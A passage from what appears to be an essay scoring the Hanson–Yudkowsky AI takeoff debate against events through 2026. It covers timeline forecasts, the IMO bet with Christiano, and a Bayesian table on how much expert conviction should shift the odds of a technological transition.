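Hanson's worst prediction was about timing. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had seen earlier waves of excitement, each based on impressive demonstrations, and didn't think the latest was different. He also argued that the chance of AI arriving early depends on how lumpy progress is. If AI would take 200 years on average but could arrive in a single leap, there would be a 1-in-200 chance of it every year. If it needed a long series of small steps, it would arrive perhaps 10% early or late, and would be very unlikely to arrive within a few years.

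His forecast can't be proven wrong until 2119, but anyone who believed it would have considered what AI did in 2026 extremely unlikely. Wiblin noted in July that models often completed software tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, but still struggled to run a small shop. Such gaps in ability seem unlikely to take a century to close.

The error probably came from measuring progress in years. Small steps can come very quickly if companies keep multiplying the computing power they use. Hanson had most of what he needed to see this, because he had written in the debate with Yudkowsky that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. He was right about what would drive progress, but he based his date on past booms, when this effect was much weaker.

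Yudkowsky avoided this kind of mistake by not giving a date. His position was "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". This was wise, but he deserves little credit for the timing.

#### How each explains the record

Yudkowsky thinks events have gone further in his direction than he had argued. He says Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each field, whereas GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had predicted. The essay reports finding no clear statement of that prediction in the debate. Yudkowsky attributes the huge computing bills to researchers not being clever enough to manage with less. This may be true, but he could have said it just as easily whatever had happened.

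He has also changed his view and can now imagine AI reaching well beyond human ability just by getting bigger, without first rewriting itself. He thinks this makes it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence. This change weakens the link between his forecast and the comparison with the origin of life, because the comparison depended on a mind that redesigns itself.

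Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over what the economy would do as AI advanced. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its trend until AI abruptly ended the world, so ordinary growth figures are no evidence against him. Christiano expected AI to have large effects well before it became overwhelming, and AI companies' revenue fits his view better. But Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Christiano gave it 8%, and AI did win one. That result should double the odds we give to the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's forecast, which is a modest change.

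Hanson has revised much less in public. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement that puts the next growth-rate transition "sometime in the next few centuries". *Updating my AI timelines* lists him among the few people who kept their timelines when nearly everyone else shortened theirs. When readers of a 2026 post asked whether he had changed his mind, he replied that he had said nothing about timescales there.

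Neither man's record settles their main dispute, because no local takeoff has happened. The essay concludes that Hanson did well by sticking to economic concepts that had already worked elsewhere. That is true of his predictions about how companies would compete and share ideas, but not of the date he predicted, which also came from a comparison with past cases.

### What a strong intuition is worth

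Bayes' rule shows how much a conviction should change a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (share of real transitions that people felt sure about beforehand ÷ share of ordinary technologies that they felt sure about)

Suppose we start from the one-in-twelve chance (odds of 1 to 11) that Laplace's rule gave for ten recent general-purpose technologies. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Conviction before real transitions | Conviction about ordinary technologies | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
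|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 5% |

Odds of 1 to 11 become 9 to 11 in the first row but only 1.8 to 11 in the second, although people were just as good at sensing real transitions. The value of the intuition depends heavily on how often people have it about technologies that turn out to be ordinary.

Some writers made this kind of prediction about the telegraph, the dynamo, nuclear power and the internet. If a few excited writers are enough to count, the 10% rate looks much too low. But we found these cases by looking for such predictions, so they can't give us the true rate. A fairer method would be to take an existing list, such as the 24 general-purpose technologies since prehistory, and search equally hard for predictions about each technology from the last few centuries.

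The record is almost useless for estimating the other rate, how often people expect a transition when one is coming. Nobody wrote down what they expected before farming began, so the Industrial Revolution is the only case left, and the leading economists of the day expected growth to stall. One case can't establish a rate, but this one doesn't support the 90% figure. If people rarely see transitions coming, a conviction that one is coming could even be slight evidence against it, as the last row shows.

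The answer also depends on who is convinced. Almost any technology has a few enthusiasts, but agreement among most of the people who work on it is rarer and so is stronger evidence. AI researchers had no such agreement in December 2024, when their median forecast for when a famous mathematics problem would be solved was thirty years away. Many have since changed their minds because of what AI has done. Someone who has already raised their forecast in response to those results would count the same evidence twice by raising it again because experts now feel sure.
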